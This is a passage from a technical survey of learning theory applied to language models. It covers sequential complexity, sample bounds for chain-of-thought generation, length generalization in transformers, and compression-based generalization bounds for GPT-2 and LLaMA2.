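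Rakhlin and colleagues also bound the complexity of neural networks whose weights have limited size, which shows that these networks are learnable in rounds. But the bound is very loose. For two layers with all size limits equal to 1, 1,000 input coordinates between −1 and 1, and a million rounds, it is about 700,000, although the complexity cannot exceed 1. Much of the excess comes from the contraction inequality, which multiplies the bound by a power of log T for each layer. *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (Block, Dagan and Rakhlin, 2021) proves a version of the inequality without these logarithms for sufficiently simple classes.

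### Functions of bounded variation

The total variation of a function is the sum of all its rises and falls. Dawid and Tewari (2022), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, use the functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] with total variation at most V to show how far the two dimensions can differ. For this class, fat_γ is below 1 + V/γ at every scale γ, while the sequential dimension is infinite.

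Suppose the class γ-shatters d points. Then some function f in the class is alternately at least γ above and at least γ below the thresholds at successive points, and another function g does the opposite. Between neighboring points, the absolute changes in f and g add up to at least 4γ, because the thresholds cancel in the sum. There are d − 1 neighboring pairs, and each function has total variation at most V, so 4γ(d − 1) ≤ 2V. Hence fat_γ is at most 1 + V/(2γ). For V = 1 and γ = 0.1, this bound is 6.

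For the sequential dimension, take functions that are 0 below a cutoff and h from the cutoff on, where h is the smaller of V and 1. With a threshold of h/2 at every node, binary search produces shattered trees of any depth. The dimension is therefore infinite for every γ up to h/2. (Dawid and Tewari state this for all γ, but a single jump cannot give a larger margin.)

The clinic's increasing functions include these jumps when V = 1, so they are learnable from independent vials but not in rounds. Limiting the slope removes this problem. Suppose a finite set of N functions approximates every function in the class to within less than γ at every input. No member of that set can approximate functions from both branches of a node in a γ-shattered tree. At each node, at least one branch therefore needs no more than half of the remaining members to approximate its functions, so the tree's depth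 is at most log₂ N. Lipschitz functions on a bounded interval have such finite approximations at every scale, and so do networks with bounded weights and inputs.

### Between independent and adversarial data

Assumptions about the data range from independent examples to examples chosen by an adversary, with several in between. For each one, the table shows which dimension must be finite at every scale to get a guarantee with absolute loss.

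| Data | Assumption | Dimension | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | one fixed distribution | fat_γ | examples must be independent |
| Mixing | distant parts nearly independent | fat_γ | fewer effective examples |
| Smoothed | no input much likelier than under a known distribution | fat_γ | an extra logarithmic factor |
| Any random process | none | sequential | covers only the observed sequence |
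| Opponent | none | sequential | ERM can fail |

A process is mixing if its parts become nearly independent as the distance between them grows. If the process also does not change over time, the theory is much like the one for independent data. For example, if tokens 1,000 positions apart were nearly independent, we could keep every thousandth token and get about 1,000 usable examples from a million tokens.

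Dawid and Tewari drop the mixing assumption. At each step of an arbitrary random process, the past determines a distribution for the next example. They measure a function by its expected loss under these distributions, averaged over the n observed steps. A class is learnable for all processes in this sense exactly when it is learnable in rounds. If the sequential dimension is infinite at scale γ, every learner has an excess loss of at least γ/500 on some process, for every n. ERM works for every learnable class in this setting, but it fails for some of them in rounds.

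One of their examples is a process whose labels are f*(x_t) plus fresh noise plus a shift that is drawn once and kept forever. The process never mixes, because even labels very far apart share this shift. If the function class is learnable from independent data and closed under adding constants, ERM with squared loss converges to f* plus the shift, which is the best prediction for that sequence. On a new sequence with a different shift, the same function would be wrong by the difference between the two shifts.

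In the smoothed setting, the opponent chooses a distribution for each input instead of the input itself, and the labels remain arbitrary. The distribution can give no event more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed base distribution. With σ = 1 the inputs are independent, and as σ approaches 0 the opponent regains full control over them. Block, Dagan and colleagues prove in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) that if the learner can sample from the base distribution, the regret exceeds the rate for independent data only by powers of log T and a factor of log(T/σ). The bound uses the ordinary fat_γ.

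This stops the binary search. If the base distribution is uniform on [0, 1] and σ = 0.01, an interval of length 0.001 has probability at most 0.1, so the opponent can't place points precisely enough to continue the search.

The general proof selects the opponent's inputs from a larger set of independent points. In each round, it draws k points from the base distribution and accepts each with probability proportional to the opponent's density there, relative to the base distribution. An accepted point has exactly the opponent's distribution. Each draw is accepted with probability σ overall, so all k are rejected with probability at most e^(−σk), or about 2 × 10^(−9) for σ = 0.01 and k = 2,000. Over 10,000 rounds, the opponent's inputs therefore almost certainly all lie among the 20 million points drawn. On a finite set of inputs, the sequential dimension is at most fat_γ times a factor logarithmic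 in the number of inputs. For half-lines on 20 million points, the sequential dimension is 24.

The learner must know the base distribution. Otherwise, its regret on half-lines is at least T/2 for T up to 1/σ, since the base distribution could be uniform on the T points that the binary search visits. The result also ignores computing time. The regret of Block and colleagues' efficient algorithms grows like a power of 1/σ instead of the logarithm of 1/σ.

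### Exact labels in rounds

If one function in the class produces every label exactly, that function has zero loss, so the regret equals the learner's total loss. This total can stay finite even over infinitely many rounds. *Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning* (Daskalakis and Golowich, 2021) bounds it using the sequential fat-shattering dimension and shows that no bound based only on that dimension can be much better. For some classes, though, the total loss is far smaller than the bound. In one such class, each output of a function encodes the whole function, so the learner makes no errors after the first round even though the dimension is infinite.

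Attias and colleagues found that the online dimension D determines the optimal total loss to within a factor of 2. D is defined using trees in which each node has an input and two possible labels. For every path through a tree, some function in the class must match the labels on that path exactly. The gap at a node is the distance between its two labels. A tree's value is the smallest sum of gaps along any of its paths, and D is the largest value over all such trees.

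An opponent can force a total loss of about D/2, because any prediction misses one of the two labels by at least half the gap between them. A learner can keep its total loss to about D by choosing each prediction so that, whatever the label is, the dimension of the remaining functions falls by at least the loss. For the hidden descriptions, only one function remains after the first label, so no tree can branch again and D is at most 1.

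For networks, exact labels make regression much easier than classification. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that, for k ReLUs with bounded weights and d input coordinates, the total squared loss can be kept to order k² log⁴ d, even if the game never ends. When d is much larger than k², the total must be at least of order k² log(d/k²). For a single ReLU without an offset, an efficient algorithm keeps the total loss below a constant that does not depend on d.

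If every wrong number has a loss of 1, however close it is, learning already fails with two ReLUs. The function max(0, x − b) − max(0, x − b − h) is 0 for x ≤ b and h for x ≥ b + h. With h = 2^(−20), an opponent can run a binary search for 20 rounds and force 20 wrong answers. But the absolute loss is at most 0.000001 per answer, so the total is less than 0.00002.

Doron-Arad and colleagues also show that for Lipschitz functions of d coordinates, the total loss under |ŷ − y|^q is finite only if q is greater than d. Squared loss therefore gives a finite total in one dimension but not in two. The errors still shrink to zero in any dimension, because a learner that predicts the midpoint of the values the Lipschitz condition allows makes at most (8L/ε)^d errors larger than ε on inputs between −1 and 1. For L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 80 errors in one dimension and about 10^19 in ten.

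### What this means for language models

Learning in rounds does provide a guarantee counted in tokens, and the tokens can depend on each other in any way. For the earlier network with 10^9 weights of 16 bits, exponential weights over all possible settings reduces the regret per round to 0.1 after about 5.5 × 10^11 rounds. The finite-class bound needs the same number of independent examples, so if each example is a document of 1,000 tokens, the bound in rounds needs only a thousandth as much text.

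But this guarantee is for a learner that would have to keep track of 2^(1.6 × 10^10) networks. It compares the learner's predictions on the observed text with those of the best network in hindsight, so it does not bound the loss of a single trained network on new text.

The intermediate assumptions also fit text poorly. A name on the first page of a novel can determine a word in the last chapter, so mixing within a document is doubtful. Smoothness is a poor fit when each input is the whole text so far, because the past then completely determines the next input, which is the current input plus the token just revealed. The next input's conditional distribution is therefore a single point, and σ can be no larger than the probability that the base distribution gives to that exact text. For 1,000 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary and a uniform base distribution, ln(1/σ) is about 10,800. The regret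 bound contains this number as a factor, and because regret per round falls at best like 1/√T, offsetting it takes about 100 million times as many rounds.

The sequential dimension accounts for worst-case sequences that ordinary text does not resemble. Suppose a class contains every rule of the form "use the modern spelling if the document's date is at least a", with dates as real numbers. These rules are half-lines, so the sequential dimension is infinite. Yet if the dates are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a few hundred documents are enough to learn the rule. An infinite dimension means that for every learner, there is some sequence of dates and spellings on which it fails, but real documents need not form such a sequence.

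## Generating many tokens and handling longer inputs

A language model generates text by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The answer to a question may come hundreds of tokens after the prompt, so we cannot use a guarantee for single predictions to determine how many examples it takes for a model to learn to answer correctly.

### Repeating one generator

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model of this process. A next-token generator f maps a sequence of tokens to the next token. Starting from a prompt, we apply the same f for T steps, appending its output to the sequence each time. The T new tokens form the chain of thought, and the last one is the answer.

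Suppose the tokens are 0 and 1, and f outputs 1 if the last two tokens differ and 0 if they match. From the prompt 01, three steps produce 1, 0 and 1, and the last of these is the answer. The training data may contain only prompts and answers, here 01 → 1, or may also include every intermediate token. The full chain gives three labeled examples of f: 01 → 1, 011 → 0 and 0110 → 1. With either kind of data, the learner must later answer new prompts. Some generator in the class F produces all the training data, so the problem is realizable.

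VC theory applies again because the generator outputs one token from a finite alphabet at each step. The scores inside a network are still real numbers, but only the chosen token affects the next step. With two tokens, the map from prompts to answers is a two-valued function, and the VC dimension of the class of these maps determines how many prompt-answer pairs the learner needs. With K tokens, Joshi and colleagues replace the VC dimension with the Natarajan dimension, and their bounds gain a factor of log K.

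If tokens were real numbers, generating them repeatedly could make a simple class unlearnable. Joshi and colleagues prove that a class of generators can have finite pseudo-dimension while the resulting maps from prompts to answers have infinite pseudo-dimension. For example, suppose each generator outputs its own constant c, between 0 and 1, after any one-number prompt, and every generator outputs the i-th binary digit of v after two numbers i and v. The generators differ only in a constant, so their pseudo-dimension is 1. But two steps from the prompt i produce c and then the i-th digit of c, so for every n, a suitable c gives any pattern of binary answers to the prompts 1, 2, …, n.

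### Counting strings

Let d be the VC dimension of a class F of generators with two tokens. The answers that a generator f in F gives to m prompts depend only on how f labels the prompts and every string it might reach from them in fewer than T steps. There are fewer than m·2^T such strings, including the prompts, so by the Sauer-Shelah lemma F can label them in at most (em2^T/d)^d ways. Shattering the prompts requires 2^m patterns of answers, so m is at most of order dT.

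When the training data include full chains, the learner can look for a generator f that reproduces every chain. Whether f does so depends only on its labels at the mT prefixes in those chains. The factor 2^T in the count becomes T, and the bound falls from dT to d log T. For 100 prompts and 20 steps, the number of strings drops from about 105 million to 2,000.

Learning from answers alone can require a number of examples proportional to T. For every d and T, Joshi and colleagues construct a class on which, for any learner given fewer than dT/2 examples, there is a correct generator for which the learner's error is at least 1/4 with probability at least 0.8.

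For a finite class F, the number of examples that suffices does not depend on the number of steps T, even if the examples show only final answers. For any T, each generator defines one map from prompts to answers, so there are at most |F| maps and (2/ε)(ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) examples suffice. For the earlier network with 10^9 weights of 16 bits, this is about 2.2 × 10^11 examples at ε = 0.1.

Full chains also make learning computationally easier. Some generators output 1 when a weighted sum of the last k tokens reaches a threshold. If the data include every token, linear programming finds suitable weights. Joshi and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these generators from answers alone.

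### Full chains: the number of steps drops out

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the remaining log T. For every class of finite VC dimension, they prove that a learner with full chains needs at most

(c/ε)(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

examples, where c depends on the class but not on T. Their proof uses sample compression:

1. Split each training chain into T labeled examples of f.
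2. However we weight these examples, a generator that fits a small number of chains, about d, is right on well over half of the total weight.
3. Some collection of such generators therefore has a correct majority at every step of every training chain. Its size is of order d*, the VC dimension of the dual class from the earlier compression scheme.
4. Store only the chains that determine these generators. Ignoring logarithms, about dd* chains are enough to reconstruct the majority vote, however long each chain is.

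The dual dimension d* can be exponentially larger than d. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removes d* from the bound by using a version of the one-inclusion graph. The number of examples needed is then of order (D + log(1/δ))/ε, where D is the DS dimension of the generators, which equals d when the alphabet has two tokens. This holds for any alphabet and any stopping rule. No general bound can be better, because a chain of one token is an ordinary classification problem. However, the learner has to build a new and usually enormous graph for every prompt.

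*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reaches the same rate for two tokens with a much simpler method. The method fits several generators to random resamples of the training chains and chooses each new token by majority vote. For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, it uses 18 generators.

Voting helps because generators may fail at different steps, which spoils their individual chains but not the vote. Each prompt has a step at which a generator trained on a random sample is most likely to be wrong. Predicting the token at that step is an ordinary one-token problem, and the training chains contain its correct labels. For most prompts, most generators are therefore right at that step, and a majority is also right at every other step. Li proves that for some classes, a single generator that reproduces all the training chains does need the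 extra factor of log T.

The table compares these results for two tokens, leaving out the confidence term and factors of log(1/ε).

| Training data | Learner | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | any generator that fits | dT/ε |
| Full chains | any generator that fits | (d log T)/ε |
| Full chains | vote from compressed sample | dd*/ε, up to logarithms |
| Full chains | one-inclusion graph | d/ε |
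| Full chains | vote over resamples | d/ε |

*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) studies how the number of mistakes depends on the number of steps when prompts arrive in rounds.

### Answers only: almost any growth

With answers alone, the dependence on T varies widely between classes. Let r be any nondecreasing function of T with whole-number values of at least 1 and r(S + T) ≤ r(S) + r(T). For each such r, Hanneke and colleagues construct a class whose maps from prompts to answers have VC dimension between r(T) and 2r(T) for every T. The VC dimension can therefore stay constant or grow logarithmically, as the square root of T, or linearly.

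The construction starts with generators that each have a hidden infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. If the input is a beginning of this sequence, the generator outputs the next digit, and otherwise it outputs 0. These generators have VC dimension 1 because no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels. If a generator labels two inputs 1, both are beginnings of its sequence, and the digit after the shorter input is 1. The longer input contains that digit, so every generator that labels the longer input 1 also labels the shorter one 1.

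After T steps, the dimension is T. For T = 3, suppose the prompts are 0, 00 and 000 and the hidden sequence begins 000101. The answers are the sequence's fourth, fifth and sixth digits, 1, 0 and 1. We can choose those digits freely, so the three prompts can receive every combination of answers. No set of more than T prompts can, because some prompt would be long enough to contain the answer to a shorter one.

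We can make the dimension grow more slowly by allowing 1s in the hidden sequences only at certain positions. The whole set of positions can be shifted by any distance. The dimension after T steps is the largest number of allowed positions in any T consecutive places. After 10,000 steps, it is 10,000 if all positions are allowed, 100 if only the squares 1, 4, 9, … are, and 14 if only the powers of two are.

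This variety rules out a dimension that would characterize sublinear growth the way the VC dimension characterizes learnability. Such a dimension would be finite exactly when growth is sublinear, and each finite value k would guarantee a sublinear bound M(k, T). Hanneke and colleagues build a sublinear rate that, for each k, eventually exceeds M(k, T), and their construction provides a class that grows at this rate. The class would need a finite dimension because its growth is sublinear, but its growth violates the bound for every finite k.

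Some known conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Joshi and colleagues show that a finite Littlestone dimension implies growth of at most order log T. Hanneke and colleagues give a weaker condition, based on how much the possible chains from a single prompt can branch.

### Why length returns for transformers

For hard-attention transformers with W weights and L layers, Yang and colleagues prove that learning from full chains takes on the order of WL log(NW)/ε examples, up to factors of log(1/ε) and the confidence term. N is the prompt length plus the number of generated tokens. For some architectures, every learner needs at least on the order of WL log(NW/L)/ε examples.

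This dependence on N is consistent with the bounds that do not contain T. The dimension d of the generators is fixed in those bounds, but a transformer that generates longer chains must also process longer inputs, and the VC dimension of transformers grows with input length. Since d is of order WL log(NW), a rate of d/ε already includes log N. Inserting this d into the bound of Joshi and colleagues would add a second logarithm, which Yang and colleagues avoid by counting regions for all steps together.

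Their upper bound applies to any transformer that reproduces all the training chains, so transformers do not need a majority vote. The lower bound shows that a cleverer use of the intermediate tokens would not help. Its proof adapts the lookup table from the single-output case, but the transformer now writes the table as intermediate tokens and looks up the answer at the last step. The tokens before the last are the same whichever entry the weights select, so they do not reveal the answer.

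As before, the growth with length depends on exact arithmetic.

### Sampled tokens

All these results assume that each prompt has one correct chain and that some generator in the class reproduces it exactly. Language models assign probabilities to tokens and usually sample from them, so even a full chain contains only one random draw from each distribution. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study generators that output the probability of the token 1. The learner has to predict the probability that the final token is 1, with excess logarithmic loss at most ε.

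If n examples are enough to learn single steps to accuracy ε/T, then n full chains of T steps are enough to learn the probability of the final token to accuracy ε. The learner trains on one randomly chosen step from each chain. The excess logarithmic loss of a whole chain is the sum of the excess losses at its T steps, so an average of ε/T per step adds up to ε. The final token's excess loss is no larger than the whole chain's, so it is also at most ε.

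Some classes need this finer accuracy. Suppose a generator outputs 1 with probability 0.01 at each step until the first 1 appears, and outputs only 1s after that. After 100 steps, the final token is 1 with probability 0.634. If the probability per step is 0.012 instead, the final probability is 0.701, so an error of 0.002 per step becomes an error of 0.067 in the final probability. At equal accuracy, no general comparison is possible, because the number of examples needed to learn from chains can exceed the number needed to learn single steps by an arbitrarily large factor.

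A learner that doesn't see the intermediate tokens needs at most on the order of T/ε times as many examples as one that sees full chains and aims for an error smaller by a constant factor. The learner can try every way of filling in the missing tokens of n chains, which gives 2^(nT) candidate predictors, and then use new examples to combine them. The factor T arises because the logarithm of the number of candidates is proportional to nT.

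For logistic generators that read the last k tokens, the loss is smaller. With k² generation steps, learning from full chains takes at most about k/ε examples, and learning from answers alone takes at most about k²/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both bounds hold for weights of any size.

Hanneke and colleagues leave open the case of several correct answers. For example, a theorem can have many valid proofs, and a loss based on matching one particular chain would count the other valid proofs as errors.

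### When no model in the class is right

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examine how errors build up over a sequence. They measure a model's error by its squared Hellinger distance from the truth, which is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all sequences, where p and q are the true and predicted probabilities of a sequence. If the true distribution belongs to a finite class F, minimizing the logarithmic loss on n sequences gives a distance of at most 2 ln(|F|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of sequence length. If the true distribution is outside F, the distance can be larger than that of the best model in F by a factor proportional to the sequence length T.

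*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. With probability 1/T the context is rare, and every token is 1. Otherwise the context is common, and the tokens are fair coin tosses. The model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. It predicts a 1 with probability σ(θ) in the rare context and σ(θ/√T) in the common one, where σ is the standard sigmoid.

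For T = 10,000, θ = 0 is exactly right in the common context, and its squared Hellinger distance from the truth is at most 0.0002. But under θ = 0, a rare sequence adds 10,000 badly predicted tokens to the logarithmic loss, which makes up for its rarity, so minimizing the loss leads to θ = 1 even with unlimited data. Each token in the common context is then 1 with probability 0.5025 instead of 0.5. These small errors add up over the whole sequence to a squared distance of about 0.06, about 300 times that at θ = 0.

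An estimator that compares whole sequences keeps the factor constant but requires an impractical optimization over pairs of models. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that minimizes a sum of per-token losses can avoid a factor of order T in general. For linear models of binary tokens with p parameters, Jiang and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm with a factor of order p or √T, whichever is smaller. Unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, no efficient algorithm that returns a model from the class can achieve a factor of smaller order than √T for all p.

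### Inputs longer than any in training

Every guarantee for independent examples so far assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. If all training inputs have at most 100 tokens and the test inputs have 200, none of the dimensions gives a bound. Learning can fail even when the class has only two functions, one that always outputs 0 and one that outputs 1 if the input contains more than 100 a's and 0 otherwise. They agree on every training input, so a learner can't tell them apart however many examples it sees.

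Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) ask in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* how long the training inputs must be. For programs of size at most c, the length complexity is the smallest N such that any two programs that compute different functions give different outputs on some input of length at most N. If we can compute N or an upper bound on it, we can in principle learn perfectly by taking the correct outputs for all inputs up to that length and searching for a program of size at most c that matches them.

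They prove that no algorithm can compute such a bound for C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the earlier positions that satisfy some condition and compare the counts. C-RASP programs recognize the same sets of strings as transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. The result holds even for two layers, and the required length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size.

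The proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable: no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Such equations break down into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x·y = z, and C-RASP can check each step by counting letters. For example, 2 × 3 = 6 is represented by xx followed by three copies of the block zzyZZY, which gives two x's, three y's and six z's. The capital letters let the program check that every block has the right size. At each y, the z's so far must outnumber the Z's by the number of x's, and at each Y, the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal.

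We can join such strings and compare their counts to build a program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. A computable length bound would tell us how far to search for an accepted string, so we could decide whether the equation has a solution. No algorithm can decide this for every equation, so no computable bound exists.

If the transformer also rounds inside attention, there is a computable bound on how long the training inputs must be, but it is exponential in the size of the transformer. Some functions need training inputs that long. For example, with p bits of precision, a one-layer transformer can detect whether an input contains at least 2^p a's. To distinguish this function from one that always outputs 0, the learner needs an input of at least 2^p tokens, or 65,536 for p = 16.

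Both results describe the hardest functions, so a particular task may need much shorter inputs. They also assume that the learner sees every input up to the given length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, instead use random samples, for transformers with fixed precision and no position encodings. They use an automaton to track whether two such transformers have disagreed. The automaton never returns to a state it has left, and it can change state at most C times, where C depends on the sizes of the two transformers and the alphabet. With an alphabet of s letters, each random letter moves the automaton out of any state that is not final with probability at least 1/s.

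Suppose the training data are n random strings of up to K letters, and the learned transformer matches the correct one on all of them. With high probability, its error rate on strings of up to any greater length is then at most of order

B/(n·a),

where B depends on the size of the transformers and a is the probability that K trials, each with success probability 1/s, give at least C successes. If K is below C, a is zero and there is no guarantee. For s = 2 and C = 20, a is about one in a million at K = 20 and 0.56 at K = 40. Doubling the length of the strings therefore reduces the number required by a factor of about 590,000. In their experiments on an artificial language, making the training strings longer was also often a better use of a fixed number of tokens than adding more strings.

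The calculation is less favorable for text. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the theorem requires a very large sample unless the training strings are longer than 50,000 times C tokens. The theorem also assumes that the tokens are chosen uniformly at random, although the result extends to some other distributions.

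## Bounds for trained language models from compression

Compression bounds are a form of the weighted bounds that Wilson favors. They depend on the model that training returned rather than on the whole class, and they are useful if that model has a low sample loss and a short description.

### A weight for each function

Before seeing any data, give each function h in a finite or countable class a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Suppose the loss ranges over an interval of length Δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true loss of a fixed h exceeds its sample loss by more than t with probability at most e^(−2mt²/Δ²). The finite-class bound uses the same t for every function. Here we choose t separately for each function so that its probability of failure is δP(h). These probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

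L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + Δ√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

This includes the function that training returns, whatever algorithm found it. Equal weights of 1/|F| give the finite-class bound again.

Descriptions of the functions provide a natural choice of weights. Each function can be given a code of 0s and 1s such that no code is the beginning of another. A sequence of fair coin tosses starts with a particular code of C bits with probability 2^(−C). It can start with at most one of the codes, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as weights. A function h with a C-bit code then has P(h) = 2^(−C), so ln(1/P(h)) is C ln 2, or about 0.69C. If the codes are compressed files, stating each file's length first adds a few bits and ensures that no code is the beginning of another.

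For a model that compresses to 10,000 bits, a million examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the gap is at most about 0.059 at δ = 0.05. A network that has memorized random labels cannot be compressed that far. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 have 10^50,000 possible labelings, so almost all of them take about 166,000 bits to describe, which makes the bound about 1.07 and therefore vacuous. The bound can still be useful for the same architecture trained on true labels if its weights compress well.

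PAC-Bayes bounds extend the method to a probability distribution over functions, Q, which the learner chooses after seeing the data. They bound the average loss of a function drawn from Q. In place of ln(1/P(h)) they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q, the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over Q, plus a small logarithmic term. They can therefore handle weights with infinitely many digits. Suppose there is a single weight, and P is uniform between −1 and 1. Each exact value has probability zero, so ln(1/P(h)) is infinite. But if all values in an interval of width 0.01 work about equally well, the learner can choose a uniform Q on that interval, and the divergence is only ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats.

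When Q puts all its probability on one function h, the divergence is again ln(1/P(h)). *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses this case because deployed systems normally run one fixed model.

### Documents as examples

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. Each example is a whole document from OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 million web pages with more than 9 billion tokens. The loss on a document is the average logarithmic loss per token, measured in bits (one nat is 1.44 bits). The paper limits the range of this loss by mixing a uniform distribution into the model's predictions with weight w, as described earlier. For w = 0.1, the range is about 18.8 bits.

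With these numbers, a gap of 2 bits allows a description of at most about 260,000 bits, or 33 kilobytes. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, which take up about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. To compress it this far, Lotfi and colleagues trained it from scratch with a method they call SubLoRA:

1. Generate the starting weights from a random seed fixed in advance, so that they add nothing to the description.
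2. Train only the last layer and parts of the attention layers, and require the change in each matrix to be a product of two thin matrices. This is called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, two matrices of rank 4 contain 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824.
3. Compute all these numbers from a shorter vector with a fixed random linear map, and train only that vector. The researchers tried lengths from 5,000 to 200,000.
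4. Round the vector's entries to 11 or 17 levels, and give common levels shorter codes.

They also tried several settings and kept the best. Recording a choice among N settings adds log₂ N bits to the description.

| Version of GPT-2 | Bound (bits per token) | Loss on held-out text (bits per token) | Bound on top-token error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 96.41% |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 | 100% |
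| Random linear map only | 14.59 | 13.85 | 96.52% |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 | 100% |
| Uniform guess | 15.62 | 15.62 | 99.99% |

The best bound is clearly lower than the loss of a uniform guess, but it applies to a poor model that often wrote ungrammatical text. The ordinary GPT-2 predicts much better, but its bound is vacuous. For larger models with up to 849 million weights, the SubLoRA bounds were between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that larger models have better bounds, but the differences are small, and the bounds on top-token error show no clear trend.

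A useful bound is easier to get when training starts from a good model, because only the changes to that model have to be described. On a test of whether two questions have the same meaning, the error bound was 35% when training started from a pretrained GPT-2 and 72% when it started from a randomly initialized one. Guessing gives 50% error. The starting model must not depend on the examples used for the bound.

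### Tokens as examples

OpenWebText has more than a thousand times as many tokens as documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to count tokens as examples even though they depend on each other.

For a fixed model, let Z_i be its expected loss on the i-th token, given all the tokens before it, minus its loss on the token that occurred. Z_i is zero on average, whatever the earlier tokens are. A sum of such terms is called a martingale.

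The proof of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the average of e^(s(Z₁ + … + Z_m)) for a positive number s. If the terms are independent, the average is a product of m averages, each at most e^(s²Δ²/8). For text, we first average over the last token while holding the others fixed. This contributes a factor of at most e^(s²Δ²/8), regardless of what came before. We then do the same for the token before it, and so on back to the first. This gives the same bound as for independent terms, known as Azuma's inequality. The weighted union bound then applies as before, with m equal to the number of tokens.

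The quantity that this bounds is

(1/m) Σᵢ E[−log₂ p(Xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)],

where x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ are the actual training tokens and only the next token Xᵢ is redrawn from its true distribution. Dawid and Tewari used the same kind of average for arbitrary random processes. It measures how well the model predicts other possible continuations of passages in the training text. It does not cover new passages, so a model could predict well after the openings of training documents and badly after all others without violating the bound.

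Lotfi and colleagues reply that many passages have several likely continuations, so memorizing the observed tokens is not enough to get a low value. They estimated this quantity for four sizes of GPT-2 and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. But larger models in one family tend to do better on both measures, so a correlation across four of them is only weak evidence. The quantity is more directly useful for designing antibodies, where biologists start from known sequences and ask which amino acid could come next.

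The larger number of examples allows much longer descriptions. The smallest GPT-2, quantized (stored with fewer bits per weight) after ordinary training, has a bound of 7.61 bits on OpenWebText. Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds for tables that predict each token from the frequencies of short token sequences. The lowest bound for a table was 10.5 bits, using one previous token. With four previous tokens, the table needed so much storage that its bound rose to 22.4 bits, while a GPT-2 limited to four tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits.

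The method was also applied to LLaMA2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, using public versions with 2 bits per weight and a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Bound (bits per token) | Bound on top-token error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.26% |
| Uniform guess | 14.97 | 99.99% |

These models write good text. The largest has the highest bound because its description is ten times as long as the smallest's, while the amount of text is the same. At w = 0.1, the gap term is about 1.2 bits for 7 billion weights and 3.6 bits for 70 billion.

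### Why the bound can improve with scale

Developers usually train larger models on more text. Under the scaling laws that DeepMind published in 2022, training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained at this ratio. Let c be the length of the model's description in nats, divided by the number of training tokens. At b bits per parameter, c is about (b ln 2)/20, whatever the size of the model.

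Finzi and colleagues also replace Azuma's inequality with one that accounts for how much the loss usually varies. Azuma's inequality allows for losses that jump between the two ends of their range. If most losses stay close to their expected values, their average is more reliable than in that worst case. The true expected values are unknown, so the researchers compare each loss with the average loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct.

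The theorem bounds the expected loss of a quantized and smoothed version of the model, measured on training passages with redrawn tokens. This loss is at most the original model's training loss plus four terms. The table gives the paper's example, with a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and c rounded to 1/9.

| Source | Term | Size (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | c ln V | 1.22 |
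| Loss variation v | v√c | 0.03 |
| Smoothing | √(2c) | 0.47 |
| Quantization | measured increase in training loss | 0.10 |

The total is about 1.8 nats, compared with a training loss of about 2 and a loss of about 11 for uniform guessing. With Azuma's inequality and w = 0.1, the gap term alone would be about 3.1.

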